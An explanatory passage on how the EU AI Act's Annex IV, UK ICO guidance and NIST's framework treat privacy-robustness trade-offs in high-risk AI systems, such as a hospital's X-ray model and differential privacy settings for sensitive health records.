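As of May 2026, the European Commission's *Annex IV* page said that a high-risk system's technical documentation must include decisions about "any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions a developer adopts to meet the AI Act's requirements for such systems. This is the nearest requirement in the adopted law to the one Allouah and colleagues describe, but it is weaker. They write that the Act explicitly mandates transparency about the trade-off between robustness and privacy, citing the Commission's original proposal rather than the law the EU later adopted. Article 15 of the adopted law doesn't mention trade-offs.

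Those requirements include Article 15. If the developer accepted a defence against membership inference that made the X-ray model easier to fool, it would have to record that decision in the documentation. But Annex IV doesn't name privacy, and it doesn't oblige the developer to tell patients about the trade-off. The documentation is for regulators and the bodies that assess the system.

The UK ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* advises organisations to identify possible trade-offs when they design or buy a system, and to look for technical ways to reduce them. They should make clear who is accountable for the final decision, include an independent approval process, and record why they adopted or rejected each technical approach in enough detail for an auditor to follow. A hospital that buys a finished model has to evaluate the trade-offs itself rather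 than rely on the seller. If it can't do this, the ICO advises choosing another product.

The same guidance warns against basing the decision on mathematics alone. Differential privacy can measure how likely someone is to be identified, but not how sensitive the revealed information would be. An ε of 1 gives the same guarantee to records of broken wrists and HIV tests, although a leak of the HIV tests could do far more harm. The consortium might therefore choose a smaller ε for the HIV tests and accept lower accuracy.

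NIST takes a similar view in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023). Measurements can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but how to settle it depends on the values at stake. Organisations should be open about their decision and able to justify it. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks adds that an organisation usually can't maximise every desirable property of an AI system at once, so it has to decide which ones matter most for the system's particular use.

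This advice doesn't require an organisation to remove every risk, and the ICO calls a "zero tolerance" approach unrealistic. But if an assessment finds a high risk to individuals that the organisation can't sufficiently reduce, UK law requires the organisation to consult the ICO before processing the data. The ICO also tells organisations to be ready to halt deployment if they can't find a balance that complies with data protection law.
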